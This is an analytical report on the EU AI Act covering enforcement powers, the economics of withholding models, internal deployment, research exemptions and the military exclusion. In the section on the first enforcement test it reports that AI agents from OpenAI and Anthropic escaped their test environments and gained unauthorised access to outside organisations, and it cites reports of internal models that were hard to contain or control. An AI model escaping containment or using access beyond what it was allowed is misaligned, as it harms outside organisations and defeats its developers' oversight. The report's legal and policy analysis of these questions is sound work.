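The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page uses the word "request", and under Article 101 the penalty for ignoring a request is another fine. Neither article describes a way for the Commission to cut off access itself. A company with European staff and customers would probably comply, but the power relies more on fines than the phrase "market restriction" suggests.

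The European Commission doesn't seem eager to use either power. It calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the stronger powers if those dialogues are not enough. An official told Tech Policy Press much the same about the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the team overseeing the most powerful models as small and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030. Enforcement was also slow under the closest precedent, the Digital Services Act. The Commission began enforcing it against large platforms in 2023 and opened several cases within months, but imposed no fines in the first year.

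Where enforcement is weak, developers can also keep selling a model without fully complying. The Act requires model providers to publish summaries of their training data. On the day the Commission's powers took effect, AIAL, a research group in Ireland, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it could not find 20 of these summaries. Some of those it did find were vague about which models they covered. A missing summary is a fairly minor breach, but one of the easiest to detect.

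### When leaving the market pays

The invented developer from the earlier example has revenue of $12 billion a year. Suppose it earns 15% of that, or $1.8 billion, in the EU, and keeps a quarter of it, $450 million, after the cost of serving those customers. The cost of training doesn't count, because the developer pays it whether or not it sells in the EU. Compliance costs $100 million a year, and the maximum fine is 3% of its total revenue, or $360 million.

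| Choice and outcome | Profit from the EU that year |
|---|---|
| Comply | $350 million |
| Stay out | $0 |
| Break the rules, escape detection | $450 million |
| Break the rules, pay the maximum fine | $90 million |
| Break the rules, pay the maximum fine, lose six months' sales | –$135 million |

In this case, a developer would make more money by selling in the market and paying the maximum fine every year than by staying out. Staying out would be more profitable than complying only if compliance cost more than $450 million a year, which might happen if the law required the developer to train a separate model.

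A developer has a stronger incentive to break the rules than to leave the market. If the only penalty is a fine, the developer does better by complying only if the chance of the maximum fine is above 28% (100 ÷ 360). If the penalty also includes six months off the market, the threshold falls to 17%. A regulator that has few staff and starts with dialogue may not make the penalty likely enough to reach either threshold, at least at first.

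If a company earns 15% of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of total turnover exceeds a year's EU profit whenever its profit margin there is below 20% (3 ÷ 15). A company with other large businesses has more reason than a pure AI company to hold back a model of doubtful legality, because the fine is based on turnover from all of them. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion, which may be more than Alphabet earns from AI models in Europe.

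Meta held back models at the highest rate. Its huge advertising revenue might help explain this, since large GDPR fines are also a share of turnover, but Google has the same exposure and held back models at a lower rate.

Delaying a model costs a developer much less than leaving the market because its older models stay on sale. If a new model would add $200 million a year to the developer's EU profit, holding it back for three months costs $50 million. The delay is worth that if it lowers the chance of the maximum fine by more than 14 percentage points ($50 million ÷ $360 million), for instance because a regulator answers an open question in the meantime. Once regulators have settled most of the questions, the developer gains little by waiting, which fits the decline that GovAI found.

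### What withholding a model achieves

A developer that withholds a model from Europe protects people there from the harms of using it, such as bad medical advice or the misuse of what they type into it. Withholding does less for Europeans whose data trained the model, since their data is in it whether or not they can use it. The developer also gives up its European revenue, which is 15% of its total in the example. The threat of losing that revenue is the EU's main leverage, so a developer that has already accepted the loss has little more to fear from the Commission.

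Withholding a model from the EU does almost nothing to reduce risks that cross borders. Someone in another country can still use the model to attack a European hospital's computers or to help design a pathogen, and the rules on systemic risk exist mostly to address such dangers. If the developer has truly kept the model off the EU market, its duties under the Act to assess those risks and report serious incidents may not apply. In that case, the Commission knows less about the model than if the developer had released it and complied. How much this reduces safety depends on whether the developer would do the same work for other markets anyway.

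The model can also reach the excluded market anyway. A check on internet addresses stops ordinary customers but not a determined attacker. A firm outside the EU might also build the model into a product and sell that product in Europe despite the developer's ban. The provider's duties then pass to that firm, which has to evaluate a model it didn't train and may be unable to test properly.

Withholding a model also achieves less when other developers release comparable ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a related decision, whether a developer should keep its weights unpublished, and concludes that the benefit lasts less time when substitutes exist. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model under a permissive licence. After that, no American developer could keep that level of capability out of circulation by withholding its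 own model. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it.

By the same reasoning, withholding a closed model in Europe denies people a capability only until an open model matches it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, adds that people can run such open models without guardrails. A European who can't get a closed model with filters and monitoring may therefore use an open one with neither. CEPS also reports that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. The largest open models need servers to run, which keeps them from casual users but not from a well-funded criminal group.

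Delays can also influence the law. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays to model access when they design AI rules. By then, the European Parliament was considering changes to make the EU's data rules more workable for AI development.

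## Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from Europe usually still sells it elsewhere, but it could instead use the model only for its own work. Researchers call a developer's use of its own model inside the company "internal deployment", whether or not a release follows. A law that takes effect when a model reaches customers may not cover this use at all.

Companies normally use models internally for some time before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Keeping a model internal permanently would be a bigger step. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain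 or control in tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Those employees were worried about safety, not looking for a way around the law. A developer would rarely keep a model internal just to avoid regulation, because it would lose the revenue from selling the model, and selling it wouldn't stop the company from using it too. More likely, a developer holds a model back for another reason, such as safety fears or a shortage of chips, and avoids the duties tied to release as a side effect.

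### Why internal use matters

The version of a model that employees use can be more dangerous than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let a model read their private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee could cause harm with such a system deliberately or through a careless instruction.

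The most worrying internal use is AI research. Amodei has said that Claude, Anthropic's model, is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", and Altman has set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, each generation could speed up the next, until people can no longer understand or control the result. Kwon and Casper point out that how a company uses its best model internally affects which models it later releases, and how soon. By the time a law tied to release applies, the developer may already have used the model to build the next one.

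When a model stays inside the company, regulators also lose the information they usually get from user complaints, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals. This leaves them more dependent on what the company chooses to disclose than regulators of other dangerous industries are. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test on people.

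### What the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If a company builds a tool to rank job applicants and uses it in its Madrid office, the Act applies even though the company never sells the tool.

For frontier developers, this wording covers only systems used in the Union, whereas the duties on systemic risk apply to models. An internal coding agent could therefore count as a system in service while the powerful model inside it was not subject to those duties.

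Two exemptions narrow the coverage further. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, along with their output, if the developer built them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, though testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

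Under Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, AI systems outside the scientific exemption remain subject to the Act even when used for research and development, so a developer can't exempt a commercial model simply by giving it to its researchers.

### Arguments over internal deployment

Pistillo sets out four ways in which the Act could cover internal systems:

1. A developer puts a system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the Union. This is the closest to the Act's wording.
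2. A developer places a system on the market when it uses the system in its own business. EU guidance on product law defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a "business related context", which need not involve a sale. Pistillo has doubts about this argument, because it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.
3. A developer whose staff use the system in a European office is a deployer in the Union.
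4. A developer outside Europe is covered if its European staff use the output of an internal system that runs abroad, such as the results of automated research.

Each of these arguments depends on a link to Europe. An American developer could probably avoid all four by giving only its American staff access to a model and keeping the output away from its European offices. A broad reading of the fourth might still apply if the model wrote code for a product sold in Europe, but Pistillo's example involves only European staff.

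The main argument against covering internal models is that the Act applies to models only once they are on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Pistillo responds that Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once it is part of a system in service. Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

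This answer is reasonable but open to challenge, because a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo rejects a loose phrase in another recital for that reason, and a developer could object to Recital 97 on the same ground.

The European Commission's guidelines support Pistillo, though less than the memorandum suggests. Pistillo quotes them as listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the rest of the example, which covers internal processes only if they are essential to serving third parties or affect people's rights. Recital 97 has the same limits.

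Much therefore depends on whether AI research is "essential" to a product. If an internal model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, its work is probably essential. The case is weaker for a model that only suggests experiments, since these may not lead to a product. The more a developer relies on internal models to build what it sells, the harder it is to argue that their use is purely internal.

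### What counts as scientific research

Pistillo reads the exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, arguing that the words "specifically" and "sole" exclude a model with several purposes. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which draws a similar line. Under REACH, work is scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented work includes developing a product or scaling up its production.

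Applied to AI, this would exempt small models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault, and models they train to work out how neural networks compute their answers. The Act would cover a system that improves training methods or uses the company's chips more efficiently, because that system would be product-oriented. On this reading, a developer that automates AI research to build better products can't use the scientific exemption.

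Pistillo acknowledges problems with both tests. Scale is a poor guide because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, is enormous. Purpose is hard to determine because a general discovery about how models learn can become the basis of the next product. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in the EU's data protection law, which includes technological development and privately funded research, and a developer could ask for the same broad reading here.

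Yew and colleagues argue that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could exploit it by reorganising product work as research. It might publish nothing, or publish findings that are useful only to someone with its hardware. It could also use the exempt period to collect patents and hire the best researchers away from rivals, then give up the exemption once it was ready to sell. Or it could let exempt data and models "leak" into its products while its managers avoid finding out.

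Precedents for research exemptions are mixed. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules, but in US patent law, several defendants failed to defend money-making work as experimental use. If courts adopt Pistillo's reading of "sole purpose", a model that ends up in a product should lose the research exemption. An authority would still need evidence of what the developer intended when it built the model, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's own files.

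### When the Act would start to apply

Pistillo argues that these provisions are consistent because they treat the periods before and after deployment differently. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts development and testing only until the developer starts using the system, internally or externally. After that, the Act applies unless the system or model exists solely for scientific research.

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to March and tests it in April. In May it gives its engineers, some of them in the EU, a coding agent built on the model. It releases the model in November. (The dates are invented.)

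| Activity | Pistillo's reading | Reading tied to release |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing, January to April | Exempt | Exempt |
| Engineers use the coding agent, May to October | Covered | Exempt |
| Public release, November | Covered | Covered |
| A separate model built and used only for scientific study | Exempt | Exempt |

The two readings differ only over the six months from May to October, but the model could be helping to build its successor during that time. If the developer never released the model, the disputed period would never end.

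Pistillo's reading is convincing for systems used in Europe, because the Act mentions a company's own use of them. It is weaker for models, because it relies on a recital and on a broad view of what is essential to a product. It also leaves unclear when testing ends and use begins. For example, engineers may test a new coding agent on real work and keep using it because it helps.

### Changing models and missing information

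Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its code of practice with California and New York law and a US federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight. The first is unclear scope, which affects more than the AI Act. The federal bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment could never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

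Another gap is that the rules rely on assessments at particular moments, while internal models can change constantly. Engineers can retrain a model on company code, connect it to new tools and make specialised copies without a release date to prompt a new assessment. The EU's code of practice asks developers to update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to think that changes have materially undermined their safety case. But the developer decides what is material, and a long series of small changes may never seem to qualify.

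A regulator often needs to know how a company trained a model and what the company uses it for before it can tell whether the law applies, but it may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Under the code, developers must submit detailed model reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model kept inside the company, the Commission would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

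The code also lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could decide that internal use is inherently low-risk. The code is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026).

### California names internal use

California's SB 53 avoids much of the argument over scope by mentioning internal use directly. Kwon and Casper list what it requires of large frontier developers:

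- Their published safety frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- They must review these assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
- They must send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter.
- They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and note whether internal use was involved.

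The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns. This protection matters more for internal models than for public ones because employees may be the only people who can see a problem.

SB 53 still has gaps. It doesn't define "extensively", so a developer can argue that a model is still in development. The state receives summaries rather than test results and has no independent way to check them. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model until it makes the model available to a third party. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies are running.

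California's SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use but less demanding. It mainly requires covered developers to describe and report their own risk management. The AI Act, if it applies to internal use, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

### The first enforcement test

In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's got into three other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents, which were the first real case to test the exemption in Article 2(8) because they happened during testing.

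According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide by early September, its first regulatory move under the Act. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) recounts that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information.

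The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or let them slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no finding against either company.

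Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an agent into service because the agent escaped, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The definitions support this, since putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agent to enter other organisations' computers.

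An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why Europeans would want the law to apply, but not which article makes it apply. The best legal basis may be the rule that real-world testing is not exempt, although it is unclear whether that rule covers an unplanned escape.

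The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally, including in testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each case separately. This goes further than the official's statement to Euronews, because it could apply to a model that never escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, responded, "That is not enough for legal certainty."

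A stronger argument for the Commission may be that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life. Under the Commission's guidelines, according to Freshfields, that life begins with the first large pre-training run. The Commission also says that systemic risks may stem from a model's development, and Fortune (2026) quotes it as listing "loss of control" among them. The Commission could then ask whether the developer had properly assessed the risk of an escape beforehand, without having to show that the escape itself put a model on the market. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter also described the possible breach as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

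But these duties apply to companies that place a model on the market. If a developer later releases the model, the Commission can look back at how it managed the risks during development. If the developer never releases it, the Commission has to rely on Recital 97 or on its broad view of internal use. The lifecycle argument is therefore weakest for the kind of model Axios described, one its developer considers too dangerous to release.

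The Commission can gather information while the scope of the exemption is still disputed. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request is punishable in itself, though a company could argue in court that the Act gave the Commission no right to ask. The Commission has more trouble working out which companies to ask about which incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the Commission's scientific advisers raised concerns that many incidents of this kind may go unreported.

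Lagodinsky told MLex that if the exemption does cover models that break out of testing, "the AI Act would need to be updated". An update could name internal use in the text, as California's law does. European legislators would also have to decide how much use, and what kind, ends the testing phase. California left that question open by using the word "extensively".

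## The military and national-security exclusion in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military, defence and national-security work, and this exclusion can last for a system's whole life, whereas the Act's exemption for testing ends once a developer releases the system or, on the stricter reading, starts using it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* gives the legislators' reasons for the exclusion and addresses several mixed cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, changing other paragraphs of Article 2 but not paragraph 3.

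The wording of the exclusion limits how much a frontier developer can gain from it. The exclusion covers only what serves military or national-security purposes exclusively, and it mentions AI systems but not AI models.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) contains a general clause, a clause on AI systems and a clause on output. Under the general clause, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect the member states' powers over national security, even when a state entrusts the work to a private company. The clause on AI systems, which matters most to companies, excludes systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...".

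The word "exclusively" greatly narrows the exclusion. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers a system for identifying people in live video for both law enforcement and national security. Law enforcement is not an excluded purpose, so the company must make the system comply with the Act. An intelligence agency that buys the system can still use it to gather intelligence without following the Act, because the words "in so far" mean the Act can apply to some uses of a system and not others.

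The exclusion applies to systems used "with or without modification", so the Act does not cover military use of an ordinary commercial product, whether the army leaves it unchanged or removes its filters first.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a private contractor that identifies people in live video for an intelligence agency is outside the Act. By the same reasoning, military bodies aren't automatically excluded. If a defence ministry used an AI system to choose between applicants for a canteen job, the purpose would be hiring, and the Act would probably apply.

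The clause on output deals with systems that nobody places on the market or puts into service in the EU. If an American company analysed satellite images on servers at home and sent a list of targets to an army headquarters in Germany, the Act's general rule on output would cover the company. This clause would exclude it as long as the output was used in the Union only for military, defence or national-security purposes. If the headquarters passed the same analysis to the police for a smuggling case, the company could lose the exclusion without knowing it.

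The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security" purposes. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a European Center for Not-for-Profit Law paper on an early draft of the Act, raised the question of whether face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count as military. The final text adds "defence" but doesn't settle the question.

### Treaty grounds and drafting history

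Recital 24 bases the whole exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence work, the recital also cites the defence policies of the member states and the Union, which Chapter 2 of Title V of the same treaty covers. These policies are subject to public international law, which the legislators considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

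ECNL objected to the exclusion on the grounds that the Act would regulate products rather than security policy. The Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and most of its requirements for systems are basic, such as accuracy and robustness. The objection is reasonable for those requirements, since a rule that software must work reliably doesn't determine whom an intelligence service watches. It is weaker for the Act's bans, because a ban on identifying people in live video would limit how the service does its job.

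The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year, Slovenia's presidency of the Council (the body that represents the member states) added national security. The final text also names defence, covers any type of entity and replaces "developed" with placing on the market and putting into service. That last change means a company can't keep a product outside the Act merely because it first built the product for military use.

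*First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal study, concludes that the final Act clearly followed the Council's position on the military and national-security exclusion. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), member states had proposed almost the same wording in 2021 for a separate law on electronic privacy, in response to a court ruling that limited their use of national-security exceptions. That attempt failed, but they got similar wording into the AI Act in the last stage of negotiations.

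### An army's targeting system, a ministry's chatbot and a police tool

The exclusion is easiest to apply to a weapon. Suppose a European company builds a system that picks out targets in drone footage and sells it only to one member state's army. The sale, the first use and every later use serve a military purpose, so the Act's rules on systems don't apply to the company or the army. ECNL had asked whether the draft exclusion would cover a company that built such a system before any army had ordered it. The final exclusion should cover that company if it offers the system only to military customers.

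If a defence ministry buys a chatbot that is also sold to civilians and uses it to plan troop movements, Recital 24 puts that use outside the Act. The developer gains almost nothing from this exclusion, since it still has all the duties that come with selling the chatbot to civilians.

A developer might gain from making a separate version of its system for a defence ministry, such as one that answers questions about explosives that the public version refuses. If only defence customers can get that version, the developer can argue that it is a separate system with an exclusively military purpose. The developer can make it cheaply by changing the filters, without training another model.

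Verfassungsblog argues that companies supplying both public-security and national-security customers will have to develop one type of system that complies with the Act and another that doesn't. This overstates the problem, because a company can sell the compliant system to both. A second version is worth making only if the national-security customer wants something the Act forbids or makes expensive. Verfassungsblog argues more convincingly that companies are unlikely to find it profitable to build systems solely for national security to avoid the Act.

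A military AI system comes under the Act if the police later use it. Suppose an army lends the police, for a week, a system that tracks people across cameras. Recital 24 covers such temporary uses and makes the body using the system responsible for compliance. Under the Commission's guidelines, the police must check compliance before using it. If the manufacturer sells the system to the police instead, the manufacturer is placing it on the market for law enforcement and takes on a provider's duties.

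A police force that adapts a tool can also become its provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The force would then have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, possibly without having seen the training data. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect most repurposed military systems to be high-risk and ask what guarantees compliance.

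Little in the AI Act currently constrains law enforcement's use of AI. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for law enforcement systems to 2 December 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). The Act's bans already apply, including limits on identifying people in live video and on predicting crimes from a person's profile. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

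### A commercial model in classified work

A frontier developer is more likely to sell a general-purpose model commercially while a government also uses it in classified work. Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems", whereas the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate, which suggests that a provider's duties for its model still apply when the military uses it.

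The structure of the Act supports this reading. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the EU decided to regulate general-purpose AI at the model level because systems like ChatGPT have no single intended purpose. A developer's duties begin when it first makes the model available on the EU market, and a later contract with an army doesn't end them.

The developer would therefore still have to keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists these among the duties of every model provider, though some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the heavier testing and security duties would also still apply. Most of this work concerns the model's weights, which may be identical for civilian and military customers.

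Reporting serious incidents is harder. Suppose a model running on a classified network helps an operator break into the wrong computers, and the break-in shuts down a hospital. The developer may never find out, because it can't see the network's logs. Even if it does, secrecy rules may stop it from telling the Commission.

A member state could invoke the general clause of Article 2(3), which protects its powers over national security from the whole Act, including the rules on models. The clause mentions only member states, so a government outside the EU could not invoke it. An American developer might therefore face a European duty to report an incident and an American duty to keep it secret.

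The exclusion most plausibly leaves in place duties concerning the model itself, but not duties to reveal a member state's classified use. This is only an interpretation. The Commission's guidelines on the exclusion concern the Act's bans, which apply to systems, so they don't address the question for models.

### A model made only for a military customer

If a developer trains a model for one European defence ministry and sells it to nobody else, the sale still seems to count as placing the model on the market under the European Commission's definition, because it is a commercial supply. The Act's military exclusion covers AI systems but doesn't mention models, so the developer might have to publish a summary of a secret military model's training data, even though the Act doesn't apply to the weapon built on that model.

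A court would probably try to avoid this. It could rely on the general clause, or reason that the treaty grounds in Recital 24 apply to military models as much as to military systems. The argument is stronger for a military model than for a commercial one, because no civilian in the EU is buying the product. But the court would have to add wording that the legislators left out of this paragraph of the Act and included in two others.

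The developer could also deliver the model only as part of a finished system. This may not help, because under Recital 97 the model would still count as placed on the market once that system was in service. The recital's exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's official questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The developer would have to argue that putting a system into service does not count as placing its model on the market if the Act excludes the system.

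American developers can mostly avoid the problem. If a company trains a model for the US military and never offers it in the EU, the model rules do not apply. Those rules have no equivalent of the clause on output, so the company could send the model's results to an allied headquarters in Europe without coming under them. It would be relying on the limits of Article 2(1), not on the military exclusion.

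### How far governments can invoke national security

In the leading case, La Quadrature du Net (2020), the Court of Justice held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law just because its purpose is national security. The case concerned telecommunications companies that had to store and process personal data for security purposes.

The court also defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's most basic interests, which includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. A threat to national security differs from the general risk of crime and disorder in its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. In later cases, it decided that neither road safety nor the organisation of the courts counts as national security. A government therefore couldn't use Article 2(3) to exempt AI for speed cameras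 or for assigning cases to judges.

This definition also helps with policing, which the Commission's guidelines place under the Act, including protection against threats to public security. The guidelines also place the work of EU agencies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex under the Act. They emphasise that the Act's exclusions should be interpreted narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary for criminal lawyers. Policing can still be hard to separate from national security, because police forces and intelligence services increasingly work together and a terrorist plot can be both a crime and a threat to the state.

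A Verfassungsblog post makes the bolder argument that Article 2(3) itself conflicts with the case law. In La Quadrature du Net, the court confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity and applied EU law where the state had imposed obligations on private companies. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction and covers private entities as well. On this view, the court's reading of the treaties would prevail over the Act.

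The argument is incomplete because the court was deciding whether governments could escape EU rules that otherwise applied to companies, whereas in the AI Act the legislators limited their own rules. It isn't obvious that a ruling about the first situation obliges the EU to regulate military contractors. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the same case that the treaty didn't require the legislators to exempt national security. If they are right, the exclusion was a political choice that the EU could reverse by ordinary amendment.

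The rulings have a more immediate effect through data protection law, which also exempts national security, but the court's limits apply to that exemption. Verfassungsblog argues that if an intelligence service uses an AI system on personal data that an internet provider or the police collected, EU data protection law still applies even though the AI Act doesn't. Data protection law could restrain a tool for watching Europeans, but would do little about a targeting system that uses images of a foreign battlefield.

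### Arguments over the exclusion

Civil society groups opposed the exclusion throughout the negotiations. In *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), an article for the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), ECNL warned that governments could revive banned systems under a national-security label. The groups rejected a blanket exemption and wanted risk assessments before and after such systems came into use. ECNL had proposed in an earlier paper that any exemption should be strictly necessary and proportionate.

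ECNL's main example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally developed for national security. Governments allegedly abused it and also used it for law enforcement. ECNL concluded that nobody can define a technology in advance as exclusively for national security, because the same tool can be used to respond to a bomb threat or to investigate a drugs case.

Under the final text of the Act, a tool sold for military or national-security use and also for other uses has to comply, and one that moves from intelligence to police work comes under the Act at that point. The exclusion therefore has to be justified for each use, not just at the first sale. But these rules help only if a regulator learns about the new use, and the people who know about it work under secrecy rules.

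Critics also think it is too late to check a military system when it reaches civilians. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) cites Aljosa Ajanovic, a policy adviser at EDRi, who says that by then regulators can't fully examine how developers collected the data, trained the models or chose their assumptions. Military training data may be classified, or people may never have consented to its use. The civilian buyer would then have to obtain the missing evidence or give up the system.

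Besliu also describes two European Defence Fund projects. One, worth €18 million, develops AI that can adapt when military data is scarce, and the other, worth €13.5 million, automates cyber-incident handling on military networks. Companies in both also develop dual-use AI, and no EU institution has the authority to track the resulting systems once the projects end. A system could therefore cross into civilian use unnoticed, though these examples don't show that one has. One of the companies, HENSOLDT, said nobody had deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes.

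Technology also moves from civilian to military use. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that dual-use AI blurs the boundaries between previously separate areas of regulation. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on the military use of commercial models, raises concerns about the personal data those models absorb in training and suggests that governments may need to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. The AI Act does not require this separation; Recital 24 expressly allows armies to use civilian systems.

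Defenders of the exclusion can reply that military AI already has rules. Constantino and van der Linden, who criticise the exclusion, list the 1907 Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions and their protocols among the laws that apply. They also cite the Netherlands' 2017 intelligence law, which requires the services to use accurate, complete data and trustworthy algorithms, requirements close to those the AI Act would have imposed. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, told Besliu that procurement and certification standards for defence systems are in practice mandatory.

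The Dutch example applies less well to states that supervise their intelligence services poorly, where the exclusion matters most. Finabel (2026), a European military research organisation, found no binding EU or international legislation on the use of AI in armed conflict.

The general laws of war still apply, but they mainly govern how states and their forces fight. They don't require a developer to evaluate a model before selling it or to report its failures to a regulator. Constantino and van der Linden add that courts usually enforce them years later, if at all. The treaty argument may justify excluding armies from the Act, but it is a weaker reason to exclude their suppliers.

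In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, Cheverton (2025) argues that civilian rules still affect defence. The paper was written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI. Rules on general-purpose AI can change which products armies can buy. Limits on police surveillance can shrink the market for tools that intelligence agencies also want and raise their price. Courts may also apply civilian liability law to military AI used outside operations.

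Cheverton presents these effects mostly as drawbacks and urges defence officials to take part in debates on civilian law. But the effects can also help armed forces. If the AI Act makes a developer test a commercial model and secure its weights, an army that buys the model benefits from that work. The army benefits less from safeguards in the surrounding system, such as filters, because the developer can remove them for a military customer.

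### Exemptions in other laws

Other laws draw the boundary in different places:

| Instrument | What it exempts | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems for military, defence or national-security purposes | The purpose must be exclusive |
| Council of Europe AI convention | National defence, and activities protecting national-security interests | National-security activities must respect international law and democratic institutions |
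| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI for national defence or security | Solely for those purposes, and specified by presidential decree |
| California's SB 53 | Conduct governed by a conflicting federal contract | The conflict must be strict |

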